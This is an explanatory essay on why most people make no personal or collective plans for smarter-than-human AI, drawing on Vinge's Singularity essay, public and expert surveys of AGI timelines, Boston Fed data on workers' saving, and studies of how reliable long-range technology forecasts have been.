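# Why most people do not plan for smarter-than-human machines, even if these may arrive in their lifetimes

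## What is the transition, and what would planning for it mean?

The transition is the period in which machines surpass human intelligence across nearly all fields, and the social and economic change that follows. Many people now say it may arrive within the lifetimes of today's adults, though experts and the public disagree widely about the date. Few seem to have changed their savings, careers or politics because of it. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what they could have done instead.

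Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all mental work. Surveys define it differently, and the same person may give a much earlier date under one definition than under another, so readers need to know the definition to interpret a forecast. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in practically every field.

The Singularity is the older name for the transition. Writers who prefer it usually stress that nobody can predict what comes afterwards, but some use it mainly for the speed of the change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the twenty-first century to bring something like 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. The difference matters for planning because people can prepare at least a little for change that is merely fast, but not for a result that nobody can foresee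 at all.

### Vinge's essay and its dates

The best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor in March 1993. It opens with the forecast that people would be able to build a superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, saw several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might, together with their users. People might join themselves so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly.

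The mechanism is one that the British mathematician I. J. Good had described in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Designing machines is itself a mental task. A machine that far surpassed every human at mental tasks could therefore design a better machine than any human could, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (Good's argument gives no figure for how long each round takes. If a round needs a new chip factory, years could separate AGI from superintelligence; if it needs only new software, perhaps weeks.)

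The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing "in thirty years" for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore added a fixed range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty years ran out in 2023, but the range has four years left. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

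The forecast rested largely on the steady growth of computing power. If it failed, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. He returned to this possibility in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), where he called long-term thinking impractical in a future that contains the Singularity.

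Vinge did more than any other writer to describe the future as opaque, but he still left room for steering it. Much of his 1993 essay, like that remark, sounds like a licence to do nothing. He wrote that past the Singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he thought that laws against smarter-than-human machines would fail because whoever obeyed them would hand the advantage to someone else. But he also thought that humans would set the initial conditions, and that small changes to these could have large effects, even if people could not be sure which change was the right one.

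He also predicted that the idea of the Singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, but that the event might still take everyone by surprise. Nearly everyone can be familiar with an idea and still change almost nothing about how they live.

### Where things stood in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, on servers at the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude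 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Rubinstein also used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof for human readers, which grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. In October, OpenAI had released several hundred mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres's roundup, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

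This isn't AGI under the definition above, which requires the ability to do nearly all mental work. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable checker for a legal strategy or a school timetable. Alpöge also spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge. Still, a sceptic in 1993 could reasonably say that computers did nothing like this and showed no sign of starting, whereas a sceptic in December 2026 has to argue about how far and how soon the ability will spread.

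### Private plans, collective plans and no plan

A private plan for smarter-than-human machines is a change that someone who takes the prospect seriously makes to their own saving, work, schooling, family or insurance decisions. For example, a student might choose nursing over law because they expect machines to take over desk work first, or a couple might put off a second child until the future looks clearer.

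Retirement saving gets the most discussion. In *how much money should we be saving for retirement*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), a contributor suggests multiplying what you would otherwise save by your estimate of the probability that transformative AI, roughly AI that remakes the economy, will *not* have arrived by the time you plan to retire. A worker who would normally save $1,000 a month and sees a 60% chance that it will not have arrived by then would save $600.

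The rule treats savings as worthless in every future where the transition comes first, which would be true if AI killed everyone or made everyone rich. The same contributor points out that in some futures between these extremes, wages fall, no adequate public income replaces them, and savings grow quickly. People who agree about the prospect of a transition can still make opposite private plans. Commenters on *eleven practical ways to prepare for agi*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, disagree about saving. One doubts that people in their twenties and thirties should save for retirement on the assumption that the world will still be roughly like that of 2026. Another replies that ordinary shares might do spectacularly well if any of today's large companies survive the change.

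A collective plan is an attempt to bring about change through votes, donations, campaigning, law or institutions. A voter might back a candidate because of her position on AI regulation. A donor might fund a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a trade union might bargain for retraining before the machines arrive.

A person can make one kind of plan without the other. A household can change its pension contributions this month without anyone's agreement, and the benefit, if there is one, goes to that household. One vote for an AI law changes very little, but the law, if it passes, covers everyone. A private plan also does nothing about the worst outcomes, because a pension is no use to someone who has died. The contributor who proposed the savings rule argues that, for people who want to do good with their money, reducing the risk of catastrophe matters many orders of magnitude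 more than being rich when the transition comes. So whether someone has cashed in a pension or saves exactly as before doesn't show whether they have a plan to reduce the danger itself.

Not planning for smarter-than-human machines means living as one would if machines were going to stay roughly as they are. An office worker who learns to use a chatbot because the manager insists on it is adjusting to today's AI, not planning for smarter machines. A family that keeps six months' expenses in the bank in case of redundancy is not planning for them either. The money would help if AI caused the redundancy, but the family would have saved it anyway.

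This definition covers both people who have considered the transition and decided to change nothing, and people who have never considered it. Suppose two colleagues, both thirty-five, each pay 10% of their salary into a pension and vote as they always have. One has thought about the transition, decided that her savings might become worthless or very valuable and that she can't tell which, and left the 10% alone. The other has never thought about it. A survey of behaviour alone would count them as the same, but the first has made a decision and can probably say what would change it, such as losing her job or seeing a law proposed that she thought worth campaigning for. The second has no decision to revise. Calling the first person's inaction a mistake requires finding a fault in her reasons, while for the second it may be enough to show that thinking about the transition would have been worthwhile.

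### The case for changing nothing

Ordinary people have a better case for carrying on as before than people who worry about AI tend to allow. The first reason is that nobody can see fifty years ahead. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether any forecast of the twenty-first century from before 1950 doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He adds that a lack of counterarguments counts for less the further ahead a forecast reaches, so failing to find the flaw in a fifty-year forecast about AI is a poor reason to reorganise one's life around it.

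Even enthusiasts grant some of this. The Australian writer Damien Broderick wrote a popular book about Vinge's idea, *The Spike*, named after the shape of the curve of progress. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) warns that trends become less reliable the farther one projects them, and calls extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith". He also cites Dan Clemmensen, who expected a superintelligence before May 2006 but thought it illogical for anyone to agree with him. Clemmensen argued that if technology advances exponentially, most of the change that produces the Singularity happens in the last year before it, so nobody can sensibly predict the date a decade ahead. Broderick found this argument persuasive, though he thought Clemmensen's date was preposterous.

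If machine capability doubled every eighteen months, a pace Broderick mentions, then ten years before the transition machines would be at about 1% of their final level. A little over a third of the total rise would come in the last twelve months. (With a doubling every year, it would be half.) Someone observing machines ten years before the transition would see very little progress and could be excused for not planning, but the lack of visible progress would not be evidence that the transition was far away.

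The dates themselves may also be biased. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly suggests that people who make hopeful forecasts about technology tend to place the predicted event just within their own life expectancy, in time to benefit from it. Kelly admits he has not checked many predictions, so this is a suspicion rather than a finding, though sensible listeners have it anyway.

Another reason not to plan for the transition is that it is only one of many upheavals that might come. There could also be a nuclear war, a pandemic far worse than the last, or a collapse of the currency. The preparations conflict, since a remote farmhouse would be useful in some of these futures and a burden in others. Someone who prepared properly for all of them would have little time left for their present life, while ignoring them all is at least consistent.

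People treat their private lives the same way. A stroke at fifty or a large inheritance can change a life as much as any technology can. These things happen to neighbours and cousins, so nobody needs a theory of machine intelligence to believe in them, yet many people have no plan for either. According to this argument, if it is sane to live like that, it is also sane to live without a plan for superintelligence.

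Each part of this argument rests on an unproved assumption. It relies heavily on the word "unlikely" but gives no probability. People do neglect personal disasters, but they may be wrong to do so. The fifty-year figure is also doubtful. *The Headlong Rush of Time*, the opening chapter of Broderick's book, mentions 2030 and 2040 as possible dates for the first steps beyond the human, and notes that many young adults expected to retire in those years. Workers with pensions already plan that far ahead. They save for old age forty years away, but assume the world will still be much like this one.

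Four explanations could account for why most people have no plans. They may not expect the transition. Broderick predicted that most people would hear of a Spike within the century and answer that it "can't be true". They may have heard the forecasts and not trust them. They may believe the forecasts but see no useful action, either because nothing a household does would matter or because nobody can say which action would help. They would then lack what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that an available action would make a real difference. Or they may expect the transition to happen to the world, as they expect the sun to burn out, without connecting it with their own job, mortgage or children.

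## Do people expect it, and do they act on what they expect?

About half of the Americans who answered a survey in autumn 2025 expected superhuman AI within five years. In a Swedish survey a year earlier, two-thirds of respondents said that AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. If the Swedish respondents are typical, most people have no plan for the transition because they don't expect one. But if the American survey is a better guide, millions of people expect superhuman AI within five years and are carrying on as usual.

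### What the public says

The American figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Of those surveyed, 49% thought that "expert-level" AI would arrive within two years, and the same share thought that superhuman AI would arrive within five. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its summary presents the results as a mandate for regulation. This is a reason to check the questionnaire, though not to discard the results.

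The polling firm's own account, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the text that respondents read first. The text defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. It added that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level AI might take months or even weeks. Respondents then answered the question "When do you think the following will be developed?" The options were "Already exists", a series of dates, "Never" and "Not sure".

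So respondents who had never considered the matter had just learned that large companies were working on it and that it might arrive quickly. The text didn't convince everyone, since few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. But the text is unlikely to have made the dates they gave later.

No campaign group sponsored the Swedish survey, which is reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 (25%) completed the form. Asked whether AI would one day give rise to computers or robots that match people at "all types of jobs", 72% said it would not. Asked the same about "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", 66% said no. Only people who said yes were asked when. About 3% of the whole sample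 expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years, and another 6% in six to ten. But 83% expected AI to produce major medical advances, so respondents weren't sceptical about AI in general.

Other American polls ask about the pace and effects of AI, and people often mistake these for questions about timing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64% said that AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63% said "too quickly". Someone can think AI is developing too quickly whether they expect AGI in 2030, in 2090 or never.

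Many more people expect AI to take jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Yet Americans still rated AI as worse than people at every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. They seem to expect a cheap substitute that employers will use even though it is worse than people, rather than superintelligence.

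### What the experts say

The most careful expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also includes superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, and a sample of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

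That wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A footnote in the same report instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

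The experts' often-quoted date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the conditional 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 gives a probability of about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039, and the probability doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person. A 45-year-old who expects to retire in 2046 without having seen AGI therefore agrees with the typical expert on the panel.

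The question also asks when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after AGI arrives. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the related complaint that the report on an earlier wave had presented answers about how future panellists would vote as though they were probabilities of rapid progress.

A bigger problem is that these forecasts are from the spring, before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and the panel has tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. In an earlier report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, about a year after that report. In the eighth wave, experts expected that by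 the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too, though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

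The ninth wave, in May and June, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It didn't produce a new date for AGI. The panel would probably give earlier dates if it answered the AGI question again today.

LEAP's public sample is more conservative than its experts. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030, and the median member of the public expected it in 2037. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the public gave 35%. So the public expects advanced AI later than the experts do in LEAP, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey half of the public expects it decades earlier.

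### Why the polls disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked about "all types of jobs", which includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, so someone could expect AI to outthink every lawyer and still say no. Wording affects experts' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about two nearly identical outcomes. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable until 2116.

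The Swedish question about superintelligence also combines two predictions, that superintelligent machines will arrive and that humans will be unable to control them. Anyone who expected such machines but thought humans would keep them under control was therefore counted as a "never".

The answer format also matters. The Swedes faced a yes-or-no question before they saw any dates, and "no" was an easy and respectable answer. The Americans chose from one list of several dates and "Never." They had also just read a page about the companies building the technology, whereas the Swedish form's only introduction said the questions were about how AI might affect society.

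The surveys also reached different people at different times. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to match the US population, and they answer forecasting questions regularly. The Swedes answered in 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so some of the Swedes may have changed their minds too. None of these surveys changed one feature at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each feature affected the answers. But if a change of wording can shift AI researchers' forecasts by 69 years, it could easily shift a member of the public's answer from "never" to "within five years".

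### Settled beliefs or answers made up on the spot?

A settled belief shouldn't change that easily, so many respondents may have had no view about when superhuman AI would arrive until a pollster asked.

In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 3,017 US households for 30 expectations, and after each one asked whether the person had held an expectation, even a rough one, before the survey. About 60% said they had one for inflation, around half for unemployment or a recession, and only 30% for the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers. Not caring doesn't fully explain this, since more than a third of the people who said a variable mattered a lot to them still had no earlier expectation of it.

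People could be wrong about whether they already had an expectation, so the economists tested the measure. Nearly everyone reported already having an expectation about whether they would die one day, and few reported one about who would win the Malaysian Super League. People who said they already had an expectation also answered faster, as they would if they were remembering an answer instead of working one out.

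People who had no expectation before being asked are more easily swayed. In one experiment, the introduction to a question about stock returns mentioned in passing a return of either 2% or 20%. The higher number raised the forecasts of people without an earlier expectation by 4.9 percentage points, and those of everyone else by 2.6. In another experiment, people read an expert forecast of inflation. Those without an earlier expectation moved further towards it, but more of the effect on them had worn off two or three days later.

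People who already have an expectation also make different decisions from those who don't. Andre and colleagues asked people to divide £10,000 between shares and other uses, and the link between expected returns and the amount invested was about 80% stronger among people who already had an expectation. In another experiment, which filled in a share allocation in advance, people without an existing expectation were nearly twice as likely to be swayed by it. They also more often leave their actual retirement contributions at the default rate. They resemble the worker in the previous section, who has never thought about the transition and pays 10% into a pension because she always has.

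A sentence about superhuman AI arriving within "months or even weeks" could, like the 20% return, most influence people who had no date in mind. The Swedish respondents may also have been improvising, since more of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human (28%). These answers aren't strictly contradictory, because a machine could outwit humanity without being able to fix a boiler, but it seems unlikely that many respondents had worked out that distinction before the survey.

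But AI is in the news far more than the federal funds rate. About half of the respondents in Bryson Gillette's survey said they had thought with some frequency about AI's long-term effects on society. Many people probably have a settled feeling that something large is coming and that they don't like it, but have never attached a date to it. They can answer a pollster based on that feeling, but they can't use it to decide whether to take out a thirty-year mortgage.

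### What worried workers do with their money

The best evidence on behaviour concerns saving. In standard economics, people who fear for their future income save more now, which is called precautionary saving. The theory therefore predicts that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI will save more.

In the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (2026), Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler found the opposite. They added questions to the New York Fed's monthly online survey of about 1,300 household heads nationwide in December 2024 and December 2025, and analysed the answers of those with jobs. The proportion who agreed that they expected to save "a lower share of my earnings" in the coming year than in the current one rose from 11% to 21%. After adjusting for income, age, recent saving and many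 other factors, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree than workers who didn't.

The cost of living explains part of the link between workers' fear of AI and their lower saving, though apparently not all of it. Suppose a warehouse clerk's rent has risen faster than his pay. He has less left to save, and he may also be gloomier about his job, so the two would appear linked in the survey even if the rent caused both. In the 2025 survey, about 41% of workers said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a smaller share, against 11% of the others. When the economists accounted for this, the effect of AI worry became slightly smaller and less certain, and the effect of being able to afford less was about twice as large. Workers who had both problems were the most likely to expect to save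 less.

The theory could also be right despite this result. People do their precautionary saving before a bad year. A worker who expects to lose her job in March will probably save less over the next twelve months, however prudent she is, because she'll be living on her savings. The group is also small, since only about 10% of workers in the 2025 survey feared for their own job, which means at most about 130 people in a panel of this size. And the economists define saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who started putting her monthly $200 into shares instead of a deposit account could count as saving less.

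These results don't show that people are planning for superintelligence. The survey asked about losing a job to AI and about the next twelve months, and a person can worry about being replaced by a chatbot without having heard of the Singularity. Worried workers seem more likely to have agreed with the statement because they expected a bad year than because they thought money would soon be worthless. The second reason should appeal most to the young, whose pensions are furthest away, but the effect was largest among worried workers over 45.

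In the same project, the Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, which summarizes this study and a companion one, reports that 10% of workers feared for their own job, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Researchers use the term self–other gap for the tendency to expect a change to affect people in general more than oneself. The gap is narrower in the Pew Research Center's data, where 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years and 31% expected one on themselves. Similarly, YouGov (2026) found that more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but they were evenly split about its effect on their own lives.

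Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If an industry of 100,000 people is going to lose 10,000 of them, all 100,000 can correctly predict layoffs and 90,000 can correctly expect to keep their jobs. But this explanation works only if job losses are limited. A machine that could do nearly all mental work would threaten more than one job in ten, so people who expect such a machine need another reason to think their own jobs are safe.

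Beliefs about large events can change what people do. *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2018) describes an experiment that gave Americans different professional forecasts of a recession. The forecasts changed what they expected for themselves, and then their spending and share purchases. Most adults, though, have lived through a recession, so they know what it does to people like them and roughly what to cut back on.

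The Boston Fed found that workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive were the most likely to say they would ask for a raise. An estimated 14% said so, compared with 6% or less of those who saw little or no gain. These workers are responding to the AI they already use. A question about next year's saving also misses the student who has dropped accountancy or the couple who have put off having a child. People might act on a forecast in decisions like these even if they don't when deciding how much to save.

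Collective plans are even harder to infer from a poll. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it was proven safe. That figure doesn't show how many would campaign for a pause, which takes far more time and money than answering a survey. Voters may also not know whom to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

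### How much disbelief can explain

In Sweden in 2024, around 70% of respondents said that the machines in question would never come, so disbelief could explain most of the inaction there. It can explain much less in the American survey, where Bryson Gillette found that 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, 23% thought something would prevent it, and the rest weren't sure.

Some of those American believers had probably never thought about it before. Suppose the share of people who already had a view on superhuman AI is similar to the share for the economy as a whole, somewhere between the 30% for the federal funds rate and the 60% for inflation. Then of the 49% of adults who said "within five years", between about 15% and 29% of all adults already expected this before they were asked. This is a guess, because none of these polls asked whether people had an existing view about AI.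 Even the low end is about 40 million Americans, far more than seem to have rearranged their lives, so disbelief can't be what is stopping the rest.

Even among people who don't expect smarter-than-human machines, disbelief may not always be the reason they don't plan. It explains a person's inaction only if she would have acted had she believed, and the workers in the Boston Fed's study who worried about a much nearer and more ordinary threat did not plan to save more. Someone with no money left at the end of the month cannot save more, whether she expects superintelligence in 2030 or never.

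## Are fifty-year forecasts too unreliable to plan on?

People who have heard that machines may overtake them by 2050, and who have the means to act, can still object that experts have promised astonishing futures before and that most of these never came. This is largely true. Whether it justifies ignoring the forecast depends on what a bad record implies about the next ten or twenty years.

### What became of earlier forecasts

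In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding text of professional futurism, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Thirty-five years later Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that about 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The graders gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

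Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates, so getting 45% right was a poor result, though it would be respectable for someone who claimed even odds. Muehlhauser rejects the kinder reading that they meant only that each item had a good chance, because they also printed a separate list of 25 "less likely" items. They suggested odds for those items from five to one against to five to one in favor (83%), so they must have rated everything on the main list higher than 83%.

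Their results varied a lot by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the items into nine groups and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. The other eight groups together must therefore have done worse than 45%. The economist John Kay had made a similar observation in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone who extended the pace of the mid-1960s would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics.

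This is only mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, because most of the computing successes describe the spread of machines that engineers could already build in 1967, when nobody could build a machine that reasons. Extending a trend can also go badly wrong in computing. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded several well-known futurists strictly and gave Ray Kurzweil a score of 7%. Luu lists among Kurzweil's methods the assumption that exponential progress must continue.

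One book and a few famous names are a small sample. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for larger collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but found very little he could use. Forecasters had seldom said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had planned to check the answers. Nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so he couldn't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Others were precise and fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

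Muehlhauser concluded that he could not say how well long-range forecasting works. This is a problem both for futurists and for anyone who says that long-range forecasts are always wrong, since both sides mostly rely on favourite examples.

The best evidence since then comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists questions about the next 25 years, and the last answers came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which national borders would change.

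They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Years ahead | Nuclear powers: specialists | Nuclear powers: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
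| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters all did worse over longer periods, but still better than guessing. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, and 9% to those that didn't. The border specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, which was no better than the other forecasters did. But they still did slightly better than if they had known in advance what share of the borders would change and given that figure for every border.

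The study included only four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock had chosen slow-moving subjects to give them a chance. He and his colleagues also extended the error curves beyond the data. Shortly after the fifty-year mark, the border forecasts became no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts were still better than that after a hundred years. A curve based on three points is weak evidence, but it suggests that fifty years is not a natural limit for every subject.

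Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may arise because the principles of bomb engineering are well understood and the causes of secession are not. AGI resembles the bomb in having large, visible programmes behind it, but it is poorly understood, like secession, because nobody has a theory of how much computing or cleverness it takes.

The transition would also be the first of its kind, so a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is only weak evidence of skill at predicting it. In 1997, Tetlock asked nuclear specialists and other forecasters for the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The specialists said 11% and the others said 18%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse.

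### How AI forecasts have moved

Forecasts about AI have changed so much that most of them must have been badly wrong at some point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the previous section with two earlier surveys in the same series. All three surveys asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

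The forecast date for the full automation of every occupation moved later, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, and then earlier, to 2116. The form of the question mattered nearly as much as the year it was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was by fixed years. For machines that do every task better than people, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

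At least one of the researchers' forecasts has already proved too cautious. They expected only a few of 39 milestones to take more than ten years, and solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of them. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge guided the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus show a larger swing. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that the average estimate of the site's users for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Five of those 45 years are time passing, so the expected date moved about forty years closer. Good forecasters change their minds when something surprising happens, and AI produced many surprises in that period. But someone who chose a career based on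 the first estimate would now have to treat that estimate as almost worthless.

A history cited in Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* suggests that people exaggerate when they say AI has always been twenty years away. Excitement about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. Early enthusiasts overestimated how fast AI would progress, but in the past few years most forecasters have underestimated it, so a sceptic who assumes that forecasts are always too early is relying on an old pattern.

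### Do forecasters just hope to live to see it?

Kevin Kelly's suspicion that people predict a wonderful event will happen just within their own life expectancy began with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions about copying human minds into computers and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched, but she didn't keep the data. Kelly then made his own chart for *The Maes-Garreau Point* and found that about half of the forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, if they all lived to be 100. This is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, and if he expects the Singularity this century, almost any date he names will fall within them.

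Later tests gave evidence against the idea. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. If Kelly were right, the predicted dates should cluster around the time the predictors could expect to die, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts, a research group, describes another test in *The Maes-Garreau Law*, using a later version of the same data. Kelly's idea implies that older people, who have less time left, should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

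These results count against the idea that people base their AI forecasts on when they expect to die, but they don't rule out a weaker preference for dates the forecaster might live to see. AI Impacts also suggests that the bias may be real for mind uploading, which would directly save the forecaster's life, but much weaker for human-level AI, which might not.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different habit, with 34% of the predictions they classed as expert putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A date in that range makes the forecaster's work seem relevant, but nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. Their report that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction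 rested on expert authority, so Kurzweil was in both groups. The habit still appeared after a rough re-sorting. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers.

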